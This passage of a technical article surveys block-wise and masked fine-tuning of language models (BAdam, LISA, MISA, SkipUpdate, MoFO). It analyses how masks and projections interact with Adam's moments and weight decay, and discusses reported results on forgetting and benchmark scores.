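| Llama 2-7B | $10^{-5}$ | 3.93 | 4.76 | 4.96 | 4.54 |
| Llama 2-7B | $10^{-6}$ | 3.93 | 4.90 | 4.81 | 4.75 |
| Llama 3-8B | $10^{-5}$ | 5.46 | below 5.46 | 6.30 | 6.27 |
| Llama 3-8B | $10^{-6}$ | 5.46 | 6.23 | 6.65 | 6.27 |

BAdam is clearly ahead on Llama 3-8B. On Llama 2-7B, the result depends on the learning rate and the choice of checkpoint. After the third epoch, full fine-tuning is ahead at both learning rates, scoring 5.16 to BAdam's 4.87 at the higher rate and 5.13 to 4.88 at the lower.

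At the higher learning rate, full fine-tuning overfitted so badly on Llama 3-8B that it scored below the starting model, and Luo and colleagues omitted its exact scores. BAdam worked well at the same rate, as one would expect if it gives each weight 1/32 as many updates. The comparison may therefore partly show that full fine-tuning needs a lower learning rate or fewer steps.

To find out how much of the benefit came from Adam, Luo and colleagues replaced it with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is plain gradient descent on small batches. They compared block-wise SGD with SGD on all the weights. For the same running time, the training losses soon became similar, but the block-wise version scored much higher on MT-bench, almost as high as BAdam. This suggests that updating one block at a time affects more than the speed of learning.

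Luo and colleagues suspect that block-wise training does better because each batch changes only one block, which preserves more of the starting model's general knowledge. But they did not test unrelated abilities before and after training, or measure how far the weights had moved. MT-bench mostly tests the skill the model learns from the instruction data, so a higher score could just as easily come from better learning or less overfitting as from better retention.

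The paper measures one property of the weight changes, their effective rank, which is the smallest number of independent directions that account for 90% of a matrix's squared change. BAdam's changes had almost the same high effective rank as full fine-tuning's, so BAdam isn't restricted to a few directions as LoRA is. But effective rank doesn't measure how far the weights moved, because halving every change in a matrix leaves its rank the same.

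Most work that followed BAdam also aims to save memory, and measures performance on the target task rather than forgetting. Half fine-tuning is an exception, because it freezes half the weights at a time to protect the model's earlier abilities.

### The convergence theorem

The theorem that a full cycle of BAdam lowers the loss, given noise-free gradients, has this form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta^{t+1}) - \mathcal{L}(\theta^t) \le -c\,\alpha K\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^t)\rVert^2$$

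Here $t$ counts cycles, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $c$ is a positive constant. The loss keeps falling until the gradient reaches zero, and the number of steps needed to bring the gradient's size below $\delta$ grows no faster than $1/\delta^2$. The proof assumes that the loss has limited curvature and that the gradients are bounded.

The theorem doesn't cover the experiments, because they used noisy gradients from small batches and learning rates far above its limit. It requires the learning rate $\alpha$ to be at most $\epsilon^2/(24LKG)$, where $\epsilon$ is the small constant in Adam's denominator, $L$ bounds the curvature and $G$ bounds the gradients. With the usual $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, $K = 100$, and both $L$ and $G$ as low as 1, the limit is about $4\times10^{-20}$, while the experiments used $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$. The theorem shows that switching blocks and resetting the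 moments needn't prevent convergence, but it doesn't explain why BAdam works at practical learning rates.

The proof for MISA, the method of Liu and colleagues, does allow for noise. It requires an extra step at the end of each turn, $\beta_1/(1-\beta_1)$ times the usual size, or nine times with the standard $\beta_1 = 0.9$. If the gradients became zero, Adam's momentum would keep moving the weights by ever smaller amounts that add up to about the same distance. MISA makes that whole move in one step before clearing the moments.

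### Choosing layers and matrices at random

BAdam gives every block the same number of turns. Another option is to pick blocks at random, perhaps favoring the more important ones. Pan, Liu and colleagues developed *LISA* (2024) after finding that LoRA fine-tuning led to weight sizes that differed consistently and sharply between layers. LISA always trains the embedding and output layers, but trains only a few randomly chosen layers in between and freezes the rest. Although the name stands for Layerwise Importance Sampled AdamW (AdamW is a common variant of Adam), all the middle layers have the same chance of selection.

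Pan and colleagues report that LISA scores 10% to 35% higher than LoRA on MT-bench and does better than full fine-tuning on some tasks. LISA uses more memory than BAdam because it always trains the embedding and output layers, which are large. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3-8B, LISA used 56.3 gigabytes and BAdam used 34.1. LISA also scored slightly below LoRA in their maths tests on two models.

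MISA selects among modules, meaning single weight matrices within a layer, and favours those with larger gradients. The rule builds on the earlier argument for random selection but lets the probabilities differ. If training picks module $b$, whose gradient is $g_b$, with probability $p_b$, a small enough gradient step lowers the loss on average by at least

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_b p_b\lVert g_b\rVert^2$$

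The way to maximise this is always to pick the module with the largest gradient, which is greedy selection. Training would then neglect many of the other modules, so Liu and colleagues add a penalty based on KL divergence that keeps the probabilities close to equal. The best probabilities are then

$$p_b = \frac{\exp(\eta\lVert g_b\rVert^2)}{\sum_j \exp(\eta\lVert g_j\rVert^2)}$$

where $\eta$ controls how strongly MISA favours large gradients. At $\eta = 0$ every module is equally likely, and a very large $\eta$ brings back greedy selection. If $\eta\lVert g_b\rVert^2$ is 1 higher for one module than for another, MISA is about 2.7 times as likely to pick it.

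MISA avoids computing every gradient before each choice by keeping a running average of each module's squared gradient, adjusted for the module's size. It updates the average only when the module is active, so the average for a rarely chosen module may be long out of date. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, but MISA takes Adam steps, whose size depends much less on the size of the gradient. Updating a module with a large gradient therefore won't necessarily lower the loss the most.

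MISA came close to full fine-tuning with an update fraction of at most 3%. On eight commonsense-reasoning tasks with Llama 3-8B, it averaged 86.6, compared with 86.7 for full fine-tuning, 85.9 for LISA, 84.8 for BAdam and 82.5 for LoRA. MISA needed 34.4 gigabytes of memory, while full fine-tuning needed 150.5. The gap in scores was larger on Qwen2.5-7B, where full fine-tuning scored 89.3 and MISA 88.5, and both BAdam and LISA scored slightly lower than LoRA.

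Updating only a small fraction of the weights at a time hurt performance much more in pre-training, where the model has far more to learn. Liu and colleagues trained a 350-million-weight model from scratch and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 21.3 with Adam, 22.1 with MISA updating up to 25% of the weights at a time, and 30.6 with MISA updating up to 3%.

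One MISA experiment comes close to measuring forgetting. Liu and colleagues instruction-tuned Mistral-7B on Alpaca-GPT4, then tested it on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. MISA scored 62.9, BAdam and LISA both scored 62.1, and LoRA scored 61.8. But their comparison leaves out the starting model and full fine-tuning, so the scores don't show whether the model lost knowledge under any of these methods, or whether it would have lost more under full fine-tuning.

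### Landscape expansion

Whatever the order or size of the blocks, the rest of the model stays frozen during each step. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Block Coordinate Descent for LLM Finetuning via Landscape Expansion*, argue that this makes block coordinate descent inefficient for two reasons. The error signal has to pass through every frozen block between the output and the active block, but this computation isn't used to update those frozen blocks. Frozen blocks that are far from their best values can also lead to poor updates, because the active block is optimized around those values.

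The two-weight network from earlier, with loss $(ab-1)^2$, shows how updating fewer weights at a time can lead to a solution farther from the starting model. Suppose training starts at $a = b = 0.1$. If $b$ stays frozen, the best value of $a$ is 10. The loss and its gradient are then zero, so $b$ doesn't move when its turn comes, and training ends 9.9 units from where it began. Updating both weights together could reach zero loss at $a = b = 1$, only about 1.3 units away. BAdam's limit of $K$ steps per turn makes such a large move in one weight unlikely.

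The remedy is to unfreeze the inactive blocks and give them lightweight updates during the same backward pass that trains the active block. The pass already has to go through many of these blocks, so their updates use computation that would otherwise be wasted. In experiments by Luo, Shen and colleagues on models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, this approach outperformed other memory-saving methods and matched Adam on the target tasks. The smaller model needed 24 gigabytes of memory and the larger one 300. For comparison, BAdam's formula gives 154 gigabytes for a 70-billion-weight model split into 80 blocks, before counting intermediate values.

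Landscape expansion also lets each batch change more than one block, so it loses the feature that was supposed to preserve general knowledge. If the earlier conjecture is right, a model trained this way should forget more than one trained with BAdam, and comparing the two would be a useful test of the conjecture.

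## Where a mask acts inside Adam

BAdam freezes whole layers, so it can leave those layers out of Adam's calculation. A mask that picks individual entries of a matrix, or picks new ones at every step, has to act within the calculation. It can zero gradients before Adam averages them, or zero parts of the update Adam computes.

For one weight, let $s_t$ be 1 if the weight may change at step $t$ and 0 if it may not. Masking the gradient puts $s_t g_t$ in place of $g_t$ in both moments:

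$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,s_t g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,(s_t g_t)^2$$

Masking the finished step leaves the moments as they are in ordinary Adam and changes only the last line:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, s_t\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

In plain gradient descent, masking the gradient and masking the update both give a step of $-\eta s_t g_t$. They also agree in Adam if the mask is fixed and there is no weight decay, because the moments of a weight that never receives a gradient stay at zero. They differ once the mask starts selecting different weights.

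### Movement on a zero gradient

Suppose a weight has a gradient of 1 at the first step, after which a mask sets its gradient to zero. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, Adam continues as follows:

| Step | Gradient | $\hat m_t$ | $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ | Move, in learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.474 | 0.707 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.299 | 0.577 | 0.52 |
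| 4 | 0 | 0.212 | 0.500 | 0.42 |

At step 2 the first moment is 0.09, and bias correction divides it by 0.19 to give 0.474. The second moment is 0.000999, and bias correction divides it by 0.001999 to give about 0.5, with a square root of 0.707. The weight therefore moves by 0.474/0.707, or about 0.67 learning rates. Later moves are smaller, but if the mask stays on, the total movement while masked is about five learning rates. That is about five times as far as the weight moved in the one step the mask allowed.

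PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, treats a zero gradient differently from a missing one. According to the documentation for *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad*, PyTorch's optimisers take a step when the gradient is 0 and skip the step when it is None, meaning that no gradient exists. Clearing the gradients between steps sets them to None by default, so a layer that takes no part in the backward pass isn't updated. But PyTorch stores one gradient for a whole matrix, so it can't set only some of the entries to None. A mask on individual entries has to use zeros instead, and Adam will keep moving the masked weights.

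In an example from the PyTorch forum thread *Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?*, Adam moved a weight from −2.6148 to −3.1908 with a learning rate of 1, even though the gradient was zero. The weight's `requires_grad` was already set to `False`, which stops PyTorch from computing new gradients but doesn't stop the optimiser from using an existing one.

### Weight decay on idle weights

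Weight decay can also move a masked weight. AdamW shrinks every weight a little before taking Adam's step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\lambda\theta$$

This line doesn't use the gradient, and the shrinkage doesn't enter the moments. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw* sets $\lambda$ to 0.01 by default. At a fine-tuning learning rate of $10^{-5}$, 10,000 steps of decay shrink an idle weight by only 0.1%. With a learning rate of $10^{-3}$ and a $\lambda$ of 0.1, which are more typical of pre-training, the same number of steps would shrink it by 63%. The pull is towards zero, so it adds to drift in the weights.

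An older form of weight decay adds $\lambda\theta$ to the gradient instead. If this happens after the mask has zeroed the gradient, $\lambda\theta$ becomes the whole gradient and Adam scales it up. A weight that should stay fixed then moves towards zero by about the learning rate at every step. Masking the finished step avoids both problems, provided that the step includes the decay. The simplest way to do this is to save the old weights, run the optimiser, and restore the entries that should not have changed.

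### Why a masked gradient shrinks the denominator

Masking gradients also changes how far Adam moves the weights that the mask selects. Suppose a random mask keeps 5% of the gradients at each step, and a weight's gradient is always $g$. Its first moment then averages $0.05g$ and its second moment averages $0.05g^2$. The square root of the latter is about $0.22g$, so the weight moves by about 0.22 learning rates per step on average. Masking Adam's finished step instead gives an average of 0.05. For an update fraction of $p$, the two averages are $\sqrt p$ and $p$.

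When gradients are pure noise, the mask has even less effect. It multiplies both the typical size of the first moment and the square root of the second by $\sqrt p$, so the typical update is as large as it would be without a mask. A gradient mask with a nominal update fraction of 5% can therefore change nearly every weight at every step, and by nearly the usual amount.

The same cancellation affects methods that protect earlier learning by removing a share $\alpha$ of the gradient along directions that mattered for earlier tasks. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) analysed these methods in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*. The second moment shrinks along with the gradient, which raises the effective learning rate in those directions by a factor of about $1/(1-\alpha)$. For $\alpha = 0.5$ the expected factor is 2, and they measured 2.14.

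One experiment tested Adam's two moments separately by giving each either the full gradient or the reduced one while training a model with 256 million weights on eight kinds of text in turn. The table shows the forgetting scores, where lower is better.

| | Full gradient in $v$ | Reduced gradient in $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient in $m$ | 12.6 | 12.1 |
| Reduced gradient in $m$ | 9.1 | 11.0 |

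Protecting the old directions in the first moment alone worked best. The top row does not fit the explanation well, because a reduced gradient in the second moment should enlarge the steps in protected directions and increase forgetting, but the score fell slightly. On a harder sequence, where the tasks' gradients overlapped more, the best combination from the table scored 14.1, worse than ordinary Adam's 13.2. It beat Adam only with an added rule that weakened the protection when overlap was high, which lowered the score to 9.4.

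### Keeping, freezing or resetting idle moments

When a mask is applied to Adam's finished step, training can keep updating the moments of the weights that aren't changing from the full gradient, freeze those moments at their last values, or reset them to zero. The figures below are for a model with eight billion weights and 32-bit moments, with first steps given as multiples of the learning rate.

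| Treatment | Memory for moments | Staleness | First step on return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep updating | 64 GB | none | as in ordinary Adam: about 1 for a steady gradient, 0.23 for pure noise |
| Freeze | 64 GB, which can sit in main memory | as old as the break | mostly old momentum; at most about 3.3 after a steady gradient |
| Reset | 2 GB with 32 equal blocks | none, but no history | about 1 for every weight with an appreciable gradient |

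Updating all the moments requires the full gradient at every step, so the backward pass can't stop early or skip the weight gradients of frozen layers. A rule that selects weights by their current momentum needs all the moments updated, because it has to compare the momentum of all the weights each time.

Freezing a weight's moments saves computation but can move the weight in the wrong direction when updates resume. Suppose its gradient was steady at 1 before the break and is steady at −1 afterwards. At the first step back, the first moment is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so the weight moves 0.8 times the learning rate in the old direction. It moves that way for six steps in all, a total of 2.4 times the learning rate, before the new gradients outweigh the old ones. Under BAdam's schedule of 32 blocks and 100 steps per turn, frozen moments would be about 3,100 steps old when a block came back, which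 is partly why BAdam deletes them.

PyTorch's SparseAdam, described in *Source code for torch.optim.sparse_adam*, freezes the moments of individual entries that receive no gradient. It is intended for cases such as embedding tables, where a batch produces gradients only for the tokens it contains. For a gradient of [0, 5, 0, 0, 9], SparseAdam updates the weights and moments of only the second and fifth entries. It still stores full-size moments, so it doesn't save the memory that BAdam does.

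SparseAdam also keeps one step count for the whole table, although bias correction should depend on how many gradients each entry has received. An entry's first update is equal to the learning rate if its first gradient arrives at step 1, about half the learning rate at step 10, and 2.5 times the learning rate at step 1,000. BAdam avoids this by restarting the step count whenever it resets the moments.

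Resetting the moments makes the first step noisy, because a single batch decides its direction. For a weight whose gradients are pure noise, that step is more than four times as long as a typical step in ordinary Adam. BAdam takes such a step once per turn of 50 to 100 steps. If a mask picked new weights at every step and reset their moments each time, every step would be a first step, and Adam would just move each selected weight by a fixed amount according to the sign of its gradient.

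### Projecting onto minor singular directions

A mask can also apply to combinations of weights, as in Subspace Tuning, the method of Chavan and colleagues. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part takes the amount of the input that lies along a direction $v_i$, multiplies it by the strength $\sigma_i$, and adds the result to the output along a direction $u_i$. The principal directions have the largest strengths. Earlier work linked them to important model functions, so Chavan and colleagues protect them and train in the minor directions that remain.

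Let the columns of $U$ and $V$ be the protected output and input directions. Subspace Tuning replaces the optimiser's change $\Delta W$ with

$$Q_{\text{out}}\,\Delta W\,Q_{\text{in}}, \qquad \text{where } Q_{\text{out}} = I - UU^\top \text{ and } Q_{\text{in}} = I - VV^\top$$

The factor on the left removes any part of the change that would add to a protected output direction, and the factor on the right removes any part that responds to a protected input direction. The remaining change connects only unprotected inputs to unprotected outputs, so the protected parts of $W$ stay the same. Chavan and colleagues usually protect 99% of the directions. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this leaves 41 input and 41 output directions, or 1,681 numbers that can vary independently out of nearly 16.8 million. The change is not sparse in the ordinary sense, because each of those numbers affects entries all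 over the matrix.

The singular vectors come from the starting model, but training can periodically recompute them from the current weights. This makes learning easier but weakens protection, since updates may later be allowed in a direction that was blocked at first. On Qwen3-8B, projection made a training step 1.5% slower. Recomputing the vectors every ten steps raised the overhead to 37.6%, or to 4.7% with the calculation split across eight GPUs.

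A fixed projection gives different results depending on whether it is applied before or after Adam, unlike a fixed mask on single weights. Adam rescales each weight separately, which can turn a permitted direction into a forbidden one. Suppose two weights may move only along the direction (1, 0.1), and their gradient points along it. Adam's first step has the same size for both weights, so it points along (1, 1), and about 40% of its squared length lies in the forbidden perpendicular direction.

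*Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) describes this problem in agents learning a series of video games. Earlier projection methods had used plain gradient descent, where projecting the gradient is equivalent to projecting the update. When Adam received projected gradients, its updates did not stay within the permitted directions, and the agents forgot earlier games. The remedy was to project Adam's updates instead.

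### The placement test on Qwen2.5-0.5B

Chavan and colleagues compared the options by training Qwen2.5-0.5B for 60 Adam steps to complete eight short prompts, such as the capital of France or the chemical symbol for gold. They protected 99% of directions and used no weight decay. Every version learned the completions almost perfectly, reaching a training loss of about $10^{-5}$. They then measured how much the loss had risen on four unrelated sentences, and how much of the total weight change lay in protected directions.

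| What the projection acts on | Rise in held-out loss | Change in protected directions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.0 | 98% |
| The gradient | 0.72 | 69% |
| The gradient and the cumulative weight change | 3.28 | 0% |
| The finished step | 0.13 | 0% |

The loss is the average negative log-probability per token, and the starting model scored about 2.81. A rise of 0.13 means the model gives the correct tokens about 12% less probability than before, and a rise of 0.72 means it gives them about half the probability it did before. With no projection, the loss reached nearly 16, which is worse than guessing at random from the model's roughly 150,000 tokens.

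Projecting the gradient alone let 69% of the weight change leak into protected directions, and projecting the finished step removed the leak. But leakage can't fully explain forgetting, because projecting both the gradient and the cumulative change also removed the leak, yet raised the held-out loss by 3.28, far more than projecting the gradient alone did. Chavan and colleagues attribute this to a badly scaled step. When Adam receives only the small projected gradient, its second moment is small too, so Adam takes larger steps in the unprotected directions. But projecting the gradient alone causes the same scaling problem, so scaling doesn't explain why the loss rose more when the leak was removed.

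Shorter steps may also explain some of the advantage of projecting last. In that version, Adam scales its step for the full gradient, and the projection then discards most of it. If a step were spread evenly over all the directions of a square matrix, projection would keep only about 1% of its length. Running the other versions at lower learning rates would show how much of the benefit comes from shorter steps, but the test used only one learning rate, $10^{-4}$. The test also used just eight examples and four sentences, so it is better evidence about leakage than about forgetting. In larger models, Subspace Tuning greatly reduced forgetting.

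### A case where projecting first worked better

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, found the opposite ordering with a different kind of projection. They trained Mistral-7B to label the sentiment of texts with arbitrary codes, using LoRA on a compressed copy of the model. The projection was meant to protect prompts that the model already answered correctly. With $h$ as the gradient of the loss on a sample of old tasks, it changes a proposed step $u$ to

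$$u - \frac{\max(0,\, h^\top u)}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\,h$$

This removes the part of the step that would raise the old loss, judging by the slope at the current weights. When it was applied to Adam's finished step, the model kept 7.07% of its old answers, barely more than the 5.43% it kept with no protection. When it was applied to the gradient before Adam, the model kept 97.83%. Accuracy on the new task was similar, at 93.2% and 92.0%. These figures are averages over eight runs. On two other sets of old prompts with stricter marking, the corresponding scores for old answers were 3.65% and 54.58%. Using a separate constraint for each type of old task narrowed the gap on the original prompts, to 70.65% after Adam and 96.74% before it.

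With the projection applied after Adam, every finished step satisfied the constraint within the set tolerance. But the constraint uses the slope of the old loss, which gives the change in loss accurately only for very small steps. If the old loss is $\tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, a step at right angles to its gradient has a slope of zero but still increases the loss. If each step is a tenth as long as $\theta$, the loss grows by 1% per step and is 3.6 times as high after 128 steps, the length of these training runs. The constraint can also fail to protect the old tasks if the sample represents them poorly or its gradient is out of date.

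This explains how a constraint on the finished step can fail, but not why the same constraint worked so well on the gradient. Even with the constraint on the gradient, the model gave only 29.89% of the old answers after 16 updates, though it recovered most of the rest later.

Subspace Tuning discards almost the whole step, while the projection of Ma and colleagues removes at most one direction per constraint, and the rest of the step can still harm performance on old tasks. Applying a projection last guarantees that the final step obeys a rule, but this reduces forgetting only if the rule protects what the old tasks depend on.

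### SkipUpdate, Magma and cautious optimisers

Random masks on finished steps have also produced good results in pre-training, which shows that a model can learn well while skipping many of its updates. Those results don't measure forgetting, because the models start from random weights and have no earlier abilities to lose.

Joo, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers*, call the simplest version SkipUpdate. At each step, the base optimiser computes a full step $\Delta_b$ for every block $b$ and updates all its moments. Then SkipUpdate applies each block's step with probability $p = 0.5$, dividing it by $p$ so that the average step stays the same:

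$$\tilde\Delta_b = \frac{c_b}{p}\,\Delta_b, \qquad c_b = 1 \text{ with probability } p, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

In each step, SkipUpdate leaves half the blocks unchanged and moves the others twice as far. This doubles the average squared length of a step, so the method gives no reason to expect the model to stay closer to its starting weights.

Their first proposition describes how this changes the loss. For small steps, with gradient $g$ and curvature matrix $H$, the loss $\ell$ after a masked step is approximately

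$$\ell(\theta - \tilde\Delta) \approx \ell(\theta) - \sum_b g_b^\top\tilde\Delta_b + \frac12\sum_{b,b'}\tilde\Delta_b^\top H_{bb'}\tilde\Delta_{b'}$$

The gradient term has the same average as without masking, because the average of $\tilde\Delta_b$ is $\Delta_b$. Terms that pair two different blocks are also unchanged on average, since their random choices are independent. When a block pairs with itself, however, the average of $c_b^2/p^2$ is $p/p^2 = 1/p$, so that term grows by a factor of $1/p$. Subtracting the loss after an unmasked step leaves

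$$\sum_b \frac{1-p}{2p}\,\Delta_b^\top H_{bb}\,\Delta_b$$

Suppose a single weight is at 1, its loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2$, and the proposed step is 0.2 towards zero. The full step gives a loss of 0.32. Under SkipUpdate, the weight either stays at 1, with a loss of 0.5, or moves to 0.6, with a loss of 0.18, with equal probability. The average loss is 0.34, which is 0.02 higher than with the full step, as the formula predicts.

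Joo and colleagues interpret the extra term as a penalty that steers training away from sharply curved directions and towards flatter regions of the loss. The proposition shows only that masking raises the expected loss after one step when curvature is positive, not that later steps avoid sharply curved directions.

Magma replaces the doubling with a factor that depends on how closely a block's current gradient aligns with its momentum. It computes the cosine similarity between them, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, and converts it to a number between 0.38 and 0.62. Magma multiplies each step by a running average of that number and still skips half the steps at random. On average, a block therefore moves 19% to 31% as far as the base optimiser would move it at the same learning rate.

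The Cautious Optimizer, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2024, also compares gradients with momentum but uses no randomness. It skips a weight when the weight's current gradient and momentum have opposite signs, because following the momentum would then tend to raise the loss on the current batch.

Joo and colleagues trained models of four sizes on web text, choosing the best learning rate for each method they ran. The table gives perplexity (lower is better). Muon is a recent optimiser that treats each matrix as a whole. Its scores come from earlier work. RMSProp resembles Adam without momentum.

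| Optimiser | 60M weights | 130M | 350M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 30.79 | 24.77 | 18.42 | 16.35 |
| Cautious Adam | 29.70 | 23.59 | 18.58 | 15.92 |
| Adam with Magma | 29.09 | 22.08 | 16.41 | 13.71 |
| RMSProp | 29.29 | 22.64 | 17.47 | diverged |
| RMSProp with Magma | 28.55 | 21.66 | 16.16 | 13.19 |
| Muon | 28.93 | 22.34 | 17.09 | 14.52 |

Tests on the 130-million-weight model measured the effects of Magma's two parts separately. RMSProp alone reached a perplexity of 22.64. Adding random skipping lowered it to 21.81, shrinking the steps lowered it to 21.92, and doing both lowered it to 21.65. Shrinking the steps without random skipping doesn't produce the curvature term, yet it achieved nearly three quarters of the combined gain, so most of the improvement doesn't require that term. Masking single entries instead of whole blocks made little difference, with random skipping reaching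 21.73 instead of 21.81.

The treatment of the unselected blocks' moments mattered much more. When Joo and colleagues updated the moments only for the selected blocks, perplexity rose sharply and stayed high for the rest of a 20,000-step run. Shrinking the step size by Magma's factor made training stable again, but the results were still worse than when all the moments were updated. BAdam resets its moments and fine-tunes without this instability, but it keeps each block active for many steps in a row and doesn't double the step size.

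## Choosing which weights to update at each step

SkipUpdate skips updates regardless of how useful they are. A mask can instead select the weights whose updates should help the target task most, so that updating only a small fraction of the weights reduces learning less. The momentum-filtered optimiser (MoFO) of Chen and colleagues selects the weights with the largest momentum. It adapts greedy selection to Adam and is meant to reduce forgetting.

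### The MoFO algorithm

MoFO treats each weight matrix and each vector of biases as a block. Its only setting beyond Adam's is the update fraction $\alpha$. At every step it does the following in each block:

1. Compute the gradient for all the weights, as in full fine-tuning.
2. Use that gradient to update both of Adam's moments for all the weights.
3. Rank the weights by the size of their momentum, $|m_t|$, and set the mask $s_t$ to 1 for the top $\alpha$ and 0 for the rest.
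4. Multiply Adam's finished step by the mask and move the weights by the result.

Step 2 updates the moments for every weight, so they never go out of date. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with $\alpha$ at 15%, MoFO updates about 2.5 million of the 16.8 million weights, then chooses again at the next training step.

Ranking within blocks updates the same share of the weights in every matrix, even one whose gradients are all small. It also suits PyTorch, which returns gradients one matrix at a time. Chen and colleagues tried smaller blocks that separated the attention heads, the parallel units a layer uses to relate tokens to one another. On Llama-2-7B, the smaller blocks lowered the score on the GSM8K word problems from 47.7 to 46.6 and the average on general benchmarks from 44.3 to 43.8.

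Skipping a weight at one step of MoFO does not raise its priority at later steps. Momentum is an average of gradients, not a sum, so a weight with a steady gradient of 0.01 keeps a momentum of about 0.01. If the cutoff in its matrix stays at 0.02, MoFO never updates the weight.

MoFO's ranking requires the current momentum of every weight, so the method does not reduce optimiser memory or backward computation, and the ranking adds a little work. With $\alpha$ at 10%, training took 4.1% longer than full fine-tuning on a one-billion-weight Llama model and about 5% longer (318 minutes instead of 302) on an eight-billion-weight one.

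The filter also works with Lion, which moves every weight by the same amount in a direction set by the sign of a smoothed gradient. Before Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-160M, it averaged 31.2 on three commonsense tests. Its average fell to 26.5 after fine-tuning with Lion and to 29.1 with filtered Lion. Their version masks the step but not the weight decay, so the unselected weights still shrink slightly.

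### Four selection rules at the same update fraction

To test the choice of momentum, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on about 39,500 maths questions and answers for two epochs, or roughly 620 steps. Each partial method updated 10% of the weights at every step. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 13.7 on GSM8K.

| How the method picks weights | GSM8K | Share of full fine-tuning's gain |
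|---|---|---|
| At random | 35.0 | 60% |
| Largest gradient | 40.2 | 74% |
| Largest momentum divided by root second moment | 42.2 | 80% |
| Largest momentum (MoFO) | 45.4 | 89% |
| All weights (full fine-tuning) | 49.4 | 100% |

The selection methods differed much less in how much general ability the model retained. The average on general benchmarks was 44.0 with random selection, 45.2 with gradient selection and 45.5 with MoFO. The starting model scored 43.9, and full fine-tuning lowered this to 38.3. About half the gap between random selection and MoFO comes from the HumanEval coding test, which has only 164 problems, so each problem is worth 0.6 points on that test.

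In this experiment, the selection rule affected learning more than retention. Updating only a tenth of the weights at a time prevented the loss of ability, whichever tenth was chosen. With random selection, the model learned much less but did not retain more ability, so the difference between the rules was not simply a trade-off between learning and retention.

A second comparison on the same task fits this pattern. Chen and colleagues compared MoFO with CoFiTune, which trains only certain modules, and with soft-masking, which reduces updates to weights that seem important for earlier abilities. GSM8K scores ranged from 34.4 for CoFiTune and soft-masking combined to 47.7 for MoFO with $\alpha$ at 15%, while the general averages all fell between 43.9 and 44.4.

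However, none of these partial methods scored below the starting model's general average, so they can't be ranked by overall forgetting. A harsher test, with a higher learning rate or a longer run, might separate them. The methods in the table also all used the same learning rate, $2\times10^{-5}$. Random selection updated each weight only about 62 times and might have caught up at a higher learning rate, perhaps with somewhat worse retention.

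### Why momentum may be the better guide

The gradient rule is mismatched with Adam because it selects weights by their latest gradient, while Adam updates them using their momentum. Suppose a weight has a momentum of 0.5 and then receives a gradient of −1. Its new momentum is $0.9\times0.5 - 0.1\times1 = 0.35$. The gradient rule may select this weight because its gradient is large, and Adam will then move it in the direction that raises the loss on the current batch.

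Dividing by the root of the second moment causes a different problem. For a small step, Adam's move on weight $i$ lowers the loss by about $\eta\, g_i \hat m_i/\sqrt{\hat v_i}$. If momentum is a fair estimate of the true gradient, this is roughly

$$\eta\,|\hat m_i| \times \frac{|\hat m_i|}{\sqrt{\hat v_i}}$$

which is the slope multiplied by the length of the move. MoFO ranks weights by the slope, and the rule that divides by the root second moment ranks them by the length of the move. At the first step all the lengths are about the same, so that rule has almost nothing to go on.

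A weight with a momentum of 0.2 and a root second moment of 1 would move by $0.2\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and lower the loss by $0.04\eta$. A second weight with 0.01 for both would move by $\eta$ but lower the loss by only $0.01\eta$. MoFO picks the first weight, which lowers the loss four times as much with a fifth of the movement. If the first weight's momentum were 0.05, MoFO would still pick it, even though updating it would lower the loss by only $0.0025\eta$. Ranking weights by the product of momentum and movement would pick the better weight in both cases, but none of the four rules does this.

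Chen and colleagues attribute the result to the stability of the ranking. Momentum smooths out the noise of single batches, so the ranking changes slowly and the same weights keep receiving updates. They suggest that the second moment evens out the differences in importance between weights and makes the ranking less stable.

An experiment on Pythia-160M compared MoFO with three other rules, including one that divides the current gradient by the root second moment. Each rule updated 3% of the weights at a time for about 200 steps. MoFO moved 29.8% of the weights by more than $2\times10^{-6}$, while the other rules moved 35.7%, 83.6% and 87.1% by more than that amount.

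With these settings, each weight receives six updates on average. Picking weights independently at random would update 99.8% of them at least once, and a fixed mask would update 3%. MoFO's updates are therefore fairly concentrated, but they still cover about ten times as many weights as it changes in one step. The count also depends on the size of the updates, because it excludes weights that moved by less than the threshold, so a rule that takes shorter steps will look more stable even if its selections change just as often.

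The test supports the claim that MoFO keeps selecting the same weights, but not that this is why it learns better. Testing the second claim would require varying how stable the selection is while keeping the selection rule the same, for example by making MoFO keep each mask for ten steps.

### Setting the update fraction

Updating a larger fraction $\alpha$ of the weights at each step lets the model learn more but eventually causes forgetting. On Llama-2-7B, updating 5% of the weights at each step gave nearly 90% of full fine-tuning's GSM8K score, and updating more than 40% matched full fine-tuning. General ability held up when $\alpha$ was below 20% and declined above that, but it stayed well above its level after full fine-tuning.

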